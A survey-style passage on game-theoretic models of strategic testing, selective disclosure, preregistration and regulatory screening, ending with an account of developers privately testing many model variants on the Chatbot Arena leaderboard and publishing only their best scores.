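The value buyers infer from silence depends only on the results the agent hides. If the agent replaces a detailed score with a certificate stating only that the score was high enough to show, the hidden results stay the same. Buyers therefore infer the same value from silence, and the agent loses nothing. If the simpler test is cheaper or more likely to produce a result, the agent will choose it.

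The resulting pass mark is low. DeMarzo and colleagues give an example that matches the earlier one with normal noise in the scores, where safe systems have a quality of 1 and unsafe ones 0. The test fails to produce a result 2% of the time. The agent then hides only scores below −0.93, and the probability of safety given silence is 0.19. If the agent instead uses a pass/fail test with that cutoff, 97% of safe systems and 82% of unsafe ones pass. A pass raises the probability of safety only to 0.54, so a principal with a threshold of 0.6 still rejects. The full score would have been worth about 0.25 to her.

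Less reliable testing makes the pass mark stricter. If the test fails to produce a result 20% of the time, buyers judge silence less harshly, so the agent hides every score below −0.11. A pass then implies a 0.61 probability of safety, just enough for approval. As missing results become very rare, the pass mark falls towards the bottom of the scale and buyers learn almost nothing from a pass.

DeMarzo and colleagues show that prices would be more accurate if systems that barely pass were grouped with those that fail, so they argue for a minimum standard set from outside. An independent monopoly certifier does not remove the problem. It also minimises the value of silence for a given number of clients, but its fee discourages some agents from testing, so it sets a higher pass mark.

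The results assume that the agent starts out knowing no more than buyers and wants the highest average price. An agent that already has good news picks a harder test to set itself apart, while a risk-averse agent picks an easier one.

### Whether the principal should see which test the agent picked

When buyers can see the agent's choice of test in this model, the agent is indifferent between tests, so we can learn little from it about the effect of showing the choice. In Shishkin's model, the agent has a reason to prefer one test over another. The principal accepts a project if its expected quality exceeds her next-best option, which only she knows. The agent thinks this option is most likely to be somewhat better than an average project.

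Testing produces evidence with a fixed probability, which Shishkin calls its reliability. When reliability is low, the agent chooses a pass/fail test. When reliability is high, the agent chooses a test that reports quality exactly in a middle range, with all higher qualities in one group and all lower qualities in another. The agent would hide low results anyway, so it has no use for detail there. It groups the high results because putting very good projects with fairly good ones raises the acceptance rate of the fairly good ones.

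Shishkin proves that the pass mark is higher if the principal cannot see which test the agent picked. The table works through one of his examples, in which quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The value of the principal's next-best option is also between 0 and 1, and is most likely to be near 0.6.

| Reliability | Pass mark if she sees the choice | Pass mark if she does not | Her extra gain from testing if she does not |
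|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.35 | None |

With a higher pass mark, the agent has nothing to show for more projects and stays silent about them. These added projects are worse than the average silent one, so they lower the average value of silent projects. If the principal can see the pass mark, a higher mark lowers her estimate of a project whenever the agent is silent, so the agent keeps the mark low. If she cannot see it, her estimate does not change with the agent's actual choice, so the agent sets a higher mark. She expects the higher mark and gains from the better test.

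As reliability improves, the two marks get closer. The mark falls when the choice is hidden, because silence looks worse and the agent prefers to let more projects pass, and rises when the choice is visible, because the added projects are then closer to the average silent one and do less damage. Above a reliability of 0.72, the agent picks the same test whether or not the principal can see its choice.

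In both models, the principal learns the design of the test from any result the agent shows. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) instead studies an agent that cannot prove which test it chose. More commonly, the principal can see some features of the design but not others.

### Making up for a hidden feature with a visible one

In *False Positives and Transparency*, Libgober (2022) shows that a principal who prefers more informative tests can still be better off not seeing a feature of the test that may bias the result. If she suspects bias, the agent may improve a feature she can see in order to reassure her.

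Numbers from Libgober's online appendix illustrate this. A system is safe with probability 0.25, and the principal decides how widely to use it. Her payoff from using it at scale s is 2s − s² if it is safe and −s² if it is not. Her best scale is therefore p, her probability that the system is safe, which gives her an expected payoff of p². The agent's payoff equals the scale if the system is safe and zero otherwise, so its average payoff before costs is also the average of p².

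The agent can run a basic test or pay for a thorough one, and the principal sees which test it chooses. The agent can also loosen the criteria for a pass at no cost. Suppose that loose criteria distort the basic test but do not affect the thorough one.

| Test | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Average of p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, strict criteria | 40% | 0% | 0.125 |
| Basic, loose criteria | 50% | 17% | 0.083 |
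| Thorough | 75% | 0% | 0.192 |

Suppose the thorough test costs the agent 0.09. If the principal sees everything, the agent runs the basic test with strict criteria, because that gives it 0.125 and the thorough test would leave it with 0.102.

If the principal cannot see the criteria, she assumes that they are loose. If she believed they were strict, the agent would loosen them, because more safe systems would pass and she would still take every pass as proof of safety. The agent also does best to loosen them when she assumes they are loose, but the basic test is then worth only 0.083 to it. The thorough test still leaves it with 0.102, because she knows that loose criteria make no difference there. The agent therefore pays for the thorough test, and the principal's payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.192.

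Whether she gains depends on the cost of the thorough test.

| Cost of the thorough test | Test if she sees the criteria | Test if she does not | Effect of hiding the criteria on her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.067 | Thorough | Thorough | None |
| 0.067 to 0.109 | Basic, strict criteria | Thorough | Rises from 0.125 to 0.192 |
| Above 0.109 | Basic, strict criteria | Basic, loose criteria | Falls from 0.125 to 0.083 |

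The agent must also be able to reassure the principal through the feature she can see. Libgober calls this relation between the two features complementarity. Here a thorough test removes the temptation to loosen the criteria, so it is worth more to the agent when the principal is suspicious. The appendix also covers the opposite case, in which the thorough test is more open to bias. With loose criteria, 88% of safe systems and 67% of unsafe ones pass it, and the average of p² is only 0.070. An agent that would pay for the thorough test if the principal could see everything chooses the basic one when the criteria are hidden, which lowers the principal's payoff from 0.192 to 0.083.

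The two corresponding conditions in Libgober's general result are that suspicion hurts the agent a lot if it leaves the visible feature unchanged, and that there is little extra bias once it improves that feature. The principal must also correctly work out what the agent would do with the hidden feature for each visible choice. Otherwise, she could suspect bias behind every basic test, even if bias hurt the agent so much that no agent would want it. That arbitrary suspicion could also push the agent towards the thorough test.

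Carlin and Boleslavsky find a similar complementarity among agents who compete for investment money. These agents work harder on a project if they can also exaggerate its promise, so investors who tolerate some exaggeration can choose from better projects.

### Registering the plan

Preregistration requires a researcher to describe a study before running it. It is meant to stop the researcher from running several studies and reporting only the one that worked. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, finds that preregistration can also lead researchers to fake results.

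In his model, an editor publishes any claim that comes with a positive result. Without preregistration, the researcher can run any number of studies in private, one after another, and can fake a positive result at any point. With preregistration, the researcher can run only one study and must either report its result or fake one.

In Felgenhauer's example, a claim is true with probability 0.5 and studies are right 80% of the time. Publication is worth 1 to the researcher if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. A study costs 0.15. Faking a result costs 0.75, which can include the expected punishment.

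After one negative result, the claim is true with probability 0.2. Faking a positive result would then bring the researcher

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.75 = 0.01.

Without preregistration, running another study is better than faking, since it brings at least 0.12. If that study also fails, the claim has only a 0.06 probability of being true, and faking would bring a loss. The researcher therefore never fakes, and gives up after four negative results. With preregistration, the researcher cannot run a second study, so the best remaining option is to fake, for a gain of 0.01.

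The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims, half of them true. The editor gains 1 from each true claim she publishes and loses 1 from each false one.

| Rule and behaviour | True claims published | False claims published | Editor's payoff per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preregistration, up to four studies | 499 | 295 | 0.204 |
| Preregistration, honest report | 400 | 100 | 0.300 |
| Preregistration, faking after a negative result | 500 | 500 | 0 |

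Felgenhauer proves that preregistration improves what gets published if the researcher prefers running one honest study to faking a result at the start, and would not gain by faking after a negative result. In the example, a faking cost slightly above 0.76 would be enough, and the editor's payoff would rise to 0.300. If either condition fails, preregistration makes publications worse or leaves them unchanged. Preregistration never turns a researcher who would have faked into an honest one, because faking is more tempting after one negative result than after several.

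This depends on the researcher minding at least a little if a published claim is false. Felgenhauer supports the assumption with an experiment by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in which people misreported a bad outcome more often when a good one had been more likely. The editor's behaviour is less realistic, because she publishes every positive result under either rule, even if she could work out that all of them might be fake.

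Preregistration in this model also limits researchers to one study, which a registry need not do. Felgenhauer applies his findings to drug trials, but a company that can register a second trial after a failed one could do that instead of faking. He also warns that researchers might get around the rule by doing trial runs before they register.

Gall and Maniadis (2017), in *Evaluating Solutions for the Problem of False Positives*, reach the opposite conclusion to Felgenhauer about fabrication, using the model of competing researchers mentioned earlier. The problem he describes disappears when faking is difficult or risky enough, so preregistration is safest where others are likely to check the data.

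### When reading the design takes effort

Publishing the design of a test does not help a principal who doesn't read it. In Felgenhauer (2017), *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, the principal sees the result for free but incurs a verification cost to learn how the agent designed the test. The paper mentions a survey in which 69% of the 562 judges who replied reported recent cases of jurors falling asleep during a trial.

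Suppose first that the agent runs one public test, which it can design freely, and the principal sees the result. As before, the agent's optimal test in the running example leaves the principal exactly at her approval threshold after a pass, so she gains nothing from approving.

That test worked for the agent because the principal knew its design. If reading the design takes her any effort, she won't read it, because even a good result would leave her no better off. But if she doesn't read it, the agent will run a test that every system passes. She expects this and rejects everything. Felgenhauer proves that no equilibrium leads to approval, however small the effort of reading. Both sides could gain from a better test, but the agent cannot commit to one, and the principal cannot commit to rejecting a test that just meets her threshold.

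Private testing can solve this problem. Suppose that reading a design costs the principal 0.10, and that the agent can run more tests in secret and choose which result to show. Felgenhauer describes an equilibrium that works as follows in the running example:

1. The agent first runs a test that reveals the truth. If the system passes, it shows the pass.
2. If the system fails, the agent usually gives up. About once in 29 times, it runs a blank test and shows that pass instead.
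3. The principal checks the design behind some passes, just often enough that a blank test is not worth its cost to the agent. She approves the systems she does not check.
4. If she checks and finds the truth-revealing test, she approves. If she finds a blank test, she knows that the first one failed and rejects.
5. If she finds any other inconclusive design, she suspects that the agent is hiding a conclusive failure, and rejects.

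Under private testing, the principal gains 0.95 per system after the cost of checking, compared with nothing under public testing. The difference comes from the last step, where she can count a mediocre test against the agent. Under public testing she has to take that test at face value, because she knows that there are no other results.

The agent's preferred equilibrium is a little worse for the principal. If a test costs the agent 5% of what approval is worth to it, 5% of unsafe systems pass the first test, and the principal gains 0.87. If more unsafe systems could pass, the agent would benefit from trying again after a failure.

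Persuasion under private testing requires the costs of both testing and checking to be low enough. In the running example, the equilibrium described above exists only if the checking cost is below 1.20. Much like the results of Arieli and Stewart, it also depends on what the principal believes when she sees an unexpected design. There is also an equilibrium in which she rejects everything.

The failure of public testing depends on the agent's freedom to design the test. If the agent can choose only between a blank test and one that reveals the truth, the principal can gain from checking. At a checking cost of 0.10, the agent then picks the truth-revealing test eight times out of nine, and the principal gains 0.83. Persuasion also becomes possible if she can commit in advance to approving a system she has checked only if the proof is conclusive.

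### What each reason for secrecy depends on

| What the principal does not see | How she can gain | What the gain depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which test a silent agent picked | The agent tests even at a cost, or sets a higher pass mark | Results sometimes fail to arrive, and a result that the agent shows reveals the test |
| A feature that can bias the result | The agent improves a visible feature | The visible feature limits the bias, at a cost in a middle range |
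| How many studies the agent ran | The agent runs another study instead of faking a result | Faking pays after one bad result but not after several |
| The agent's other results | The agent runs a test that is worth checking | Reading a design is costly, and she treats a mediocre design as a sign of hidden failures |

Like Herresthal's result on the amount of testing, the preregistration result does not require a suspicious principal, because the editor publishes every positive result anyway. The other three gains require a principal who assumes the worst about what she cannot see, and the laboratory evidence suggests that people only partly do this. Suppose that a third of principals in Libgober's example with a cost of 0.09 believed the hidden criteria were strict. This is roughly the share of credulous readers that would account for the errors in the urn experiment. The agent would then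 get 0.104 from the basic test with loose criteria and 0.102 from the thorough test, so it would switch to the basic test, and hiding the criteria would harm principals.

A principal who could require the thorough test in that example would not need to rely on suspicion. She would get her 0.192 with nothing hidden, and the agent would accept because 0.102 is more than the 0.063 it would get without any test.

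## Limiting the tests an agent may choose, and getting it to reveal them

A principal can sometimes do better by letting an agent choose from a short list of permitted tests than by requiring a particular one. The agent often knows something about its own system before formal testing begins, so the principal can learn from which test it picks.

### What an agent's pick reveals

Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025), in *Delegating Experiments*, study a principal who decides which tests are acceptable but cannot pay the agent or promise to approve on weak evidence. Their main example is a drug regulator that issues guidance on clinical trials. The agent wants approval whether or not its system is safe, and has a private opinion of how likely that is. It pays for its own testing and may decline to test. The principal sees which test the agent picks and the result, so only the agent's opinion is hidden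 from her.

Suppose half of all agents are confident and have systems that are safe with probability 0.5, while the other half are doubtful and have systems that are safe with probability 0.25. Approval is worth 1 to the agent. The principal has her usual payoffs and threshold of 0.6, and she will accept either of two tests.

| | Thorough test | Light test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 90% | 50% |
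| Unsafe systems that pass | 10% | 5% |
| Cost to the agent | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Confident agent's net payoff | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Doubtful agent's net payoff | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The costs follow the formula in the paper. If a test passes a share a of safe systems and a share b of unsafe ones, its cost is proportional to

(a − b) × log[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))].

If the principal permits both tests, confident agents pick the thorough one and doubtful agents the light one, so she can infer from the choice which kind of agent she faces. She gains 0.44 per system. If she required the thorough test, doubtful agents would not test at all and she would gain 0.38. If she required the light test, every agent would take it and she would gain 0.28.

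The agents sort themselves because a confident agent benefits more from a test that distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. An agent whose system is safe with probability p passes with probability b + p(a − b). The difference a − b, which medical statisticians call *Youden's index*, measures how much an agent's chance of passing depends on its opinion. The index is 0.80 for the thorough test and 0.45 for the light one. Wittbrodt and Yoder show that whenever a list of pass/fail tests sorts agents by their opinions, a more confident agent never takes a test with a lower index than a less confident agent does.

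Their first theorem states that if agents with different opinions pick the same test from a list, some other list that separates them is at least as good for the principal. This is not obvious, because revealing doubts can drive agents away. In one of their examples, the principal's threshold for approval is a 2/3 probability of safety, the average system is safe with probability 1/3, and the only permitted test is right 90% of the time. A pass raises the probability of safety to 9/11, so the principal approves. But the most doubtful agents have systems that are safe with probability 1/8, and for them a pass raises it only to 9/16. If the principal could identify these agents, she would reject them even after a pass, so they would not pay for the test. She would be better off without those approvals, because 9/16 is below her threshold.

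The proof extends this reasoning by first letting each type of agent keep the test it had on the old list, but with the principal now learning its type. If knowing the type would lead her to reject it even after a pass, she gives it a test meant for more doubtful agents, or no test. Further adjustments keep the other types from switching, and none of these changes makes her worse off.

### Why too many good systems fail

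To sort the agents, the principal has to accept a less accurate test from the confident ones. If she knew who was confident, she could require accuracy of up to about 95% before they found the test too expensive. With the light test on the list, they would switch to it if she required much more than 91%.

The light test is worth 0.11 more to a confident agent than to a doubtful one. This gap is the difference in their opinions (0.25) times the test's index (0.45). The principal can make the test less tempting by lowering its index, but then doubtful agents take a worse test.

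Wittbrodt and Yoder prove that in the best list, every type except the most confident takes an inefficient test, meaning that some other test would be better for one side and no worse for the other. For types between the most confident and the most doubtful that still test, the test fails more safe systems than any efficient test that would be better for both sides, and more than the test the principal would demand if she knew the agent's type. The share of unsafe systems that pass can be too high or too low. The list may contain no informative test that the most doubtful agents are willing to take, even though there is one that both sides would prefer to no test.

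So more good systems fail than would if the principal knew the agents' opinions. Requiring a single test would not solve the problem, because the best list of allowed tests is at least as good for her as any single test.

### Tests that the agent can blur

So far the agent has run its chosen test as specified. In *Delegated Information Provision*, Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser (2026) assume instead that a designer can forbid tests but cannot stop the agent from garbling the ones that remain. The designer can be the principal, setting rules in advance, or a third party who wants her to be well informed. The rules can limit how informative the evidence is, but they cannot guarantee a minimum. The paper's examples include laws on which evidence prosecutors may present and privacy rules on which data a platform may use.

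Bilotta and colleagues show that a ceiling on how informative the agent's test may be can help a designer who wants more information only if it leads to a test that is neither more nor less informative, in Blackwell's sense, than the one the agent would freely choose. If she permits everything that the agent would freely choose and more, the agent blurs the results back to its free choice. If she permits only blurrier versions of that choice, she loses information.

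In the paper's worked example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal accepts if expected quality exceeds the value of her next-best option, which only she knows and which is most likely to be near 0.5. An unrestricted agent reports the exact quality of anything below 0.25 and gives everything above that the same good grade, with an average quality of 0.625. The best restriction permits only a test that shows whether quality is above or below 1/3. The table gives the principal's gain over having no information.

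| What the principal learns | Her gain | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.0% |
| What the agent freely chooses | 0.033 | 52.6% |
| Whether quality is above 1/3 | 0.039 | 51.9% |
| The exact quality | 0.056 | 50.0% |

The restriction raises the principal's gain from 59% to 70% of what she would gain from exact knowledge, and it lowers the agent's chance of acceptance by less than one percentage point.

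The free agent puts qualities between 0.25 and 0.33 in its good grade. The restricted agent cannot single them out, because the permitted test shows them only as part of a low group with an average quality of 1/6. It could blur the test by moving some of the low group into the good grade at random, and each system it moved would be accepted 74% of the time instead of 7%. But this would lower the average quality of the good grade, which would then lose acceptances. That loss would equal the gain for the first few systems moved and exceed it after that, so the agent reports the result as it is.

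In general, let x and y be the average qualities of the lower and upper groups, G(m) the chance of acceptance at expected quality m, and g(m) the slope of G. The agent has no incentive to blur if

G(y) − G(x) = g(y)(y − x).

The left side is what the agent gains by moving one system up, and the right side is what it loses on the rest of the upper group.

Bilotta and colleagues prove that every restriction worth considering leads to *double censorship*. Qualities below a first cutoff are revealed exactly, those between the first and second cutoffs form one group, and those above the second form another. The agent's free choice is the special case with no middle group. In the example, the best first cutoff is zero. The designer can shrink the top group, where the agent would hide the most, only by widening the middle one.

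They also prove that some restriction always beats free choice in their main model. Combining qualities into a narrow middle group loses very little information, because those qualities are almost the same. As the group narrows, this loss shrinks relative to the gain from a more accurate top group.

The result holds only if the agent is unsure of the principal's threshold. If the agent knows the threshold, as in the running example, it blurs any permitted test until a pass only just justifies approval, so no restriction helps the principal. The paper applies its result to platforms that recommend products and earn a commission on sales. Limiting the data a platform may use can benefit consumers even if they do not value privacy, provided the platform cannot tell exactly what it would take to persuade each of them.

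### When only the agent knows which tests it can run

A principal cannot draw up a list of permitted tests if she does not know which tests exist. In Gan and Li (2026), *Screening for Choice Sets*, only the agent knows its choice set. It can report all or part of the set, but it cannot claim a test it does not have. The principal can evaluate any test once she hears of it. She commits in advance to what she will do after each possible report, including which test to use and how to respond to its result.

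If the principal knew the choice set and only needed the agent's cooperation, she could easily deter hiding. She would commit to what Gan and Li call a "shoot-the-agent" mechanism, which gives an agent with an incomplete report the worst outcome she can impose without its help. In the running example, she would reject the system whatever the result. But when she does not know the choice set, she cannot tell an agent with few tests from one that is hiding some, so she would also punish agents that had reported everything.

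In the earlier example, half of agents can run one test and half can run five. If the principal knew each agent's capacity, she would approve 65% of one-test agents and 50% of five-test agents, so five-test agents have reason to claim they can run only one test.

Gan and Li make both claims equally attractive. The principal still approves an agent that declares five tests if it passes at least four. If an agent declares one test and passes it, she approves it by lottery, with probability 0.77. Both kinds of agent now have a 50% chance of approval, so a five-test agent loses nothing by telling the truth. The principal's gain is 0.51 per system, compared with 0.39 from the best rule based on results alone and 0.54 if she knew the capacities.

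To get this, she has to turn away nearly a quarter of the one-test agents that pass, although each pass would justify approval. If fewer than about one agent in five can run five tests, she does better to approve every one-test agent that passes and raise the approval rate of five-test agents to the same level, 65%, by accepting most of those with only three passes. If one agent in ten can run five tests, this gives her 0.32, compared with 0.23 from results alone and 0.35 with known capacities.

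This mechanism does not work if the agent can test in secret. An agent that can run five tests could declare only one, run all five in private and show a passing result. The principal therefore has to hear the declaration before any testing and see the declared tests being run, so the mechanism is more useful for learning what an agent could do than for policing what it has already done.

The paper's main assumption is that choice sets are nested, meaning that of any two agents, one can do everything the other can. Capacities satisfy this, since an agent that can run five tests can also run one. The assumption fails if one agent has only the strict test from earlier and another has only the lenient one, because neither set contains the other.

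With nested sets, agents report truthfully as long as those with more tests never get a lower payoff than those with fewer, and no agent gets less than it would by reporting nothing. The optimal mechanism therefore divides the agents, ordered from the smallest choice set to the largest, into ranges of two kinds. In some ranges, the principal does what she would do if she knew the set. In the others, she keeps the agent's payoff constant, however many more tests it reports. She needs a constant payoff only where the agent would otherwise lose by revealing better tests.

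Gan and Li apply this to an agent that has a test of some accuracy and can also use any blurred version of it. The principal initially thinks the system is probably unsafe. A more accurate test passes fewer systems because it passes fewer unsafe ones by mistake. An agent with an accurate test would therefore prefer to hide it. The optimal rule is a quota with a minimum standard. The principal guarantees a fixed chance of approval to any agent whose evidence can meet her standard, and approves the strongest results first. An agent with a weak test has some of its passes rejected, while one with a very accurate test may blur it so that some failing systems pass and fill the quota. More accurate tests do not raise the agent's chance of approval, but they improve the selection of systems the principal approves.

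The model builds on Armstrong and Vickers (2010), which studies delegated project choice. As Gan and Li describe it, the agent in that work privately sees which projects are feasible and proposes one, and the principal decides in advance which proposals she will accept. She cannot randomize between accepting and rejecting. In the capacity example, a principal who could not randomize would gain at most 0.41, by accepting one pass from agents that declare one test and three passes from agents that declare five.

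### Making bad applicants drop out

An approval rule can also sort agents before testing begins, by determining which of them find it worthwhile to apply. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of drug companies that know whether their drugs work. A trial costs $10 million. An ineffective drug passes with probability 0.05 and an effective one with probability 0.80.

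If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a trial of an ineffective drug earns $5 million on average, half the trial's $10 million cost. Companies with ineffective drugs therefore stay away, and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the same trial earns $50 million on average, for a net gain of $40 million, so companies with ineffective drugs apply too. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective, although the statistical test has not changed.

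Bluffing does not pay if

chance of a false pass × profit from approval ≤ cost of the trial.

The highest safe chance of a false pass is therefore the cost divided by the profit, which is 10% for the $100 million drug and 1% for the $1 billion drug. Tetenov had connected the permitted error rate to this ratio in 2016.

Unlike most of the rules discussed so far, this one deters companies with ineffective drugs even if they can hide failed trials. Such a company could run another trial, but each one costs another $10 million and on average earns no more than that.

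Suppose that agents in the running example know whether their systems are safe, and that each test costs half of what approval is worth. Testing is then worthwhile only if the system has more than a 50% chance of passing, so agents with safe systems, which pass 90% of the time, test, while agents with unsafe systems, which pass 40% of the time, do not. The principal's gain rises from 0.30 to 0.90. If agents can retry in private until they pass, it rises to 1.00.

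The gain disappears if agents know no more than the principal. An agent that thinks its system is safe with probability 0.5 expects to pass 65% of the time, so it tests, and the principal gains only 0.30. The cost still prevents secret retries, because after a failure the agent would expect to pass a second test only 47% of the time. But if tests cost the agent almost nothing, bad applicants apply and retry until they pass.

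Bates and colleagues compare three simplified versions of how the US Food and Drug Administration judges evidence, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Evidence required | Chance that an ineffective drug is approved | Profit above which bluffing pays | Average gain from bluffing if approval brings $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.06% | $80 billion | −$44 million |
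| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion | None |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.9% | $1 billion | $444 million |

The agency uses more judgement than these rules imply, and the third is looser than its usual practice, though it did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one that was not. The cost of a trial is also uncertain, since published estimates for late-stage trials range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper uses a low figure because a company that wanted to bluff would choose small, cheap trials. Its main warning is that a looser standard attracts worse applicants. People who want to relax the agency's standards because patients would gain from faster approval often leave this out of their calculations and take the set of applicants as given.

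Instead of simply approving or rejecting a drug, the regulator could let a company earn more profit the stronger its evidence was. A company still cannot expect to make money by testing a drug it knows is ineffective if the permitted profit, averaged over the results such a drug might produce, is no more than the cost of the trial. To meet this condition, the permitted profit divided by the cost of the trial must be what statisticians call an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is ineffective.

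Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants gets the best worst-case outcome if and only if bluffing is not profitable under her rules. If it is profitable, a population made up almost entirely of bluffers leaves her worse off than approving nothing. Otherwise, bluffers stay away and she loses nothing. She should let companies choose any rule that deters bluffers, at least if her benefit from a good product rises in proportion to its sales. Companies with good products then choose all-or-nothing approval, with a false-pass rate equal to the ratio of cost to profit. For products with small markets, this rate can be more lenient than the usual 5%.

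All this takes the cost of a trial as given, but companies may also choose between trials. According to Bates and colleagues, Min's *Screening for Experiments* (2023) considers firms of different sizes that decide whether to finance cheap or expensive trials.

### A choice of standards

In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) consider agents that are unsure whether their products work but know how promising they are. Any single standard is too strict for the promising products or too lenient for the unpromising ones. The principal therefore offers several contracts, each with its own statistical threshold, upfront cost and reward for approval.

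Suppose approval is worth $100 million. There are 1,000 promising products, which work with probability 0.5, and 1,000 long shots, which work with probability 0.2. The lenient contract costs $20 million, and its test passes 80% of effective products and 5% of ineffective ones. The strict contract costs $5 million, and its test passes 46% of effective products and 0.5% of ineffective ones. An agent with a promising product expects to make $22 million from the lenient contract and $18 million from the strict one, so it picks the lenient contract. An agent with a long shot expects to break even on the lenient contract and make nearly $5 million from the strict one, so it picks the strict contract.

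| Standard | Effective products approved | Ineffective products approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient for all 2,000 | 560 | 65 |
| Strict for all 2,000 | 325 | 7 |
| Each agent picks | 493 | 29 |
| One intermediate standard for all | 479 | 29 |

The last row uses the single standard that lets through as many ineffective products as the two contracts do, if trial results are normally distributed. Compared with that standard, offering a choice lets through 14 additional effective products. The gain is modest because the two thresholds are only illustrative, and a principal who tailored them to the products could do better.

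The paper's main theorem is that, for any mix of agents, the principal can set costs and rewards so that each agent picks the threshold she would have chosen for it if she had known its opinion. Agents with better products have to receive a higher payoff than the rest, or they would not reveal themselves. But much of this extra payoff comes from a more lenient test, which the principal wants them to have anyway, so the added financial cost compared with offering a single contract can be very small.

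This is a much better outcome than in Wittbrodt and Yoder's model, where the best list fails too many good systems. Agents sort themselves for the same reason in both models, with the more optimistic ones taking the test with the higher Youden's index. The outcomes differ because a principal who controls costs and rewards can make a test less tempting by raising its price, while one who controls only the list has to make the test itself worse. Few regulators set both the cost of a trial and the profit from approval. Shi and colleagues find that if the reward is fixed, the details of the test determine which agents the principal can sort. They also assume that agents cannot influence results, as when an outside party verifies the data, and decide only whether to take part and on what terms.

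### Publication as the reward

A journal editor has even less control, since the only reward she can offer is publication and she usually cannot change what a study costs. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, ask which studies she should publish when her rule affects which ones researchers run. Each published study takes up some of readers' limited attention.

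Suppose that true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that readers assume an effect is zero unless they read otherwise. The net benefit to readers of publishing a study is then the square of the effect they expect after reading it, minus 1 for the attention it takes. If studies measure effects exactly, the editor would like to publish only those that find an effect larger than 1 in either direction. She would publish 32% of studies, for an average net benefit of 0.48 per study, counting the unpublished ones.

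But a researcher will not run a study that costs more than the chance of publication is worth. If the exact study costs 80% of the value of a publication, the editor has to publish 80% of results, including effects as small as 0.25, and her net benefit falls to 0.20. A cheaper study with some measurement error may then be better. If the variance of its error is a quarter of the variance of the true effects, the editor would publish 26% of such studies, for a net benefit of 0.33. She therefore prefers the noisier study if it costs the researcher at most 26% of the value of a publication. If the exact study cost only 50%, she would prefer the exact study, with a net benefit of 0.43.

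In the second part of the paper, researchers can bias their results, but they incur a loss that grows with the size of the bias. Readers take published results at face value. If the editor published every result above a fixed cutoff, researchers whose results fell just below it would exaggerate them to exceed it. She could remove the temptation by judging studies on their design alone, but she would then publish many results that don't change readers' beliefs.

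Under the best rule in the model, the editor raises the cutoff above which she always publishes, and publishes results just below it some of the time. She chooses these probabilities so that researchers do equally well by exaggerating or reporting honestly. She still accepts some mild exaggeration, because a slightly biased study does little harm compared with the benefit of publishing a result that matters to readers.

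Jagadeesan and Viviano also examine a rule that accepts only preregistered experiments. If experiments are expensive and readers' attention is scarce, the editor would have to publish too many dull results to make experiments worth running. She does better to accept cheaper observational studies too, even though researchers may have manipulated some of them. Felgenhauer objected that preregistration can push researchers into faking results. Here the rule prevents manipulation, but it takes up too much of readers' attention.

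## Private testing and selective reporting in AI evaluation

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Readers seldom learn how much testing preceded a published result. One well-documented exception is a public leaderboard where some developers privately tested many variants of a model before publishing a score.

### Meta's 27 private variants

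Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks language models by user votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

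Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a developer could enter several unreleased variants under code names, see their scores, and publish only the score of the variant it released. To find out who owned the code-named models, they collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. They traced 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. These counts rely on the models' own answers. The three months also included Meta's preparations for the Llama 4 release, so other developers may have tested as heavily at other times.

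Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and used its models for an experiment. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The paper also simulates the gain from testing many variants, but its figures are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main discussion gives about 50 points for 20.

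Private testing also benefits developers by showing them the prompts that users type. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a small model on different mixtures of data and compared it with a reference model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The small model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, although its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. In the game-theoretic models, a private test gives the agent a result to show or hide, but here it also helps the agent do better on the next test.

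### Luck and real differences between variants

Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. It pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the training experiment does not show what a developer would gain on the leaderboard itself. It also noted that the scores of Cohere's two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

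The main disagreement was about the size of the gain. In Arena's own simulation, a developer that tests 50 identical variants and collects 3,000 votes on each gains about 11 points. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the 100-point figure depended entirely on the spread of the simulated scores, and that the simulation behind it mixed up real differences between variants with luck.

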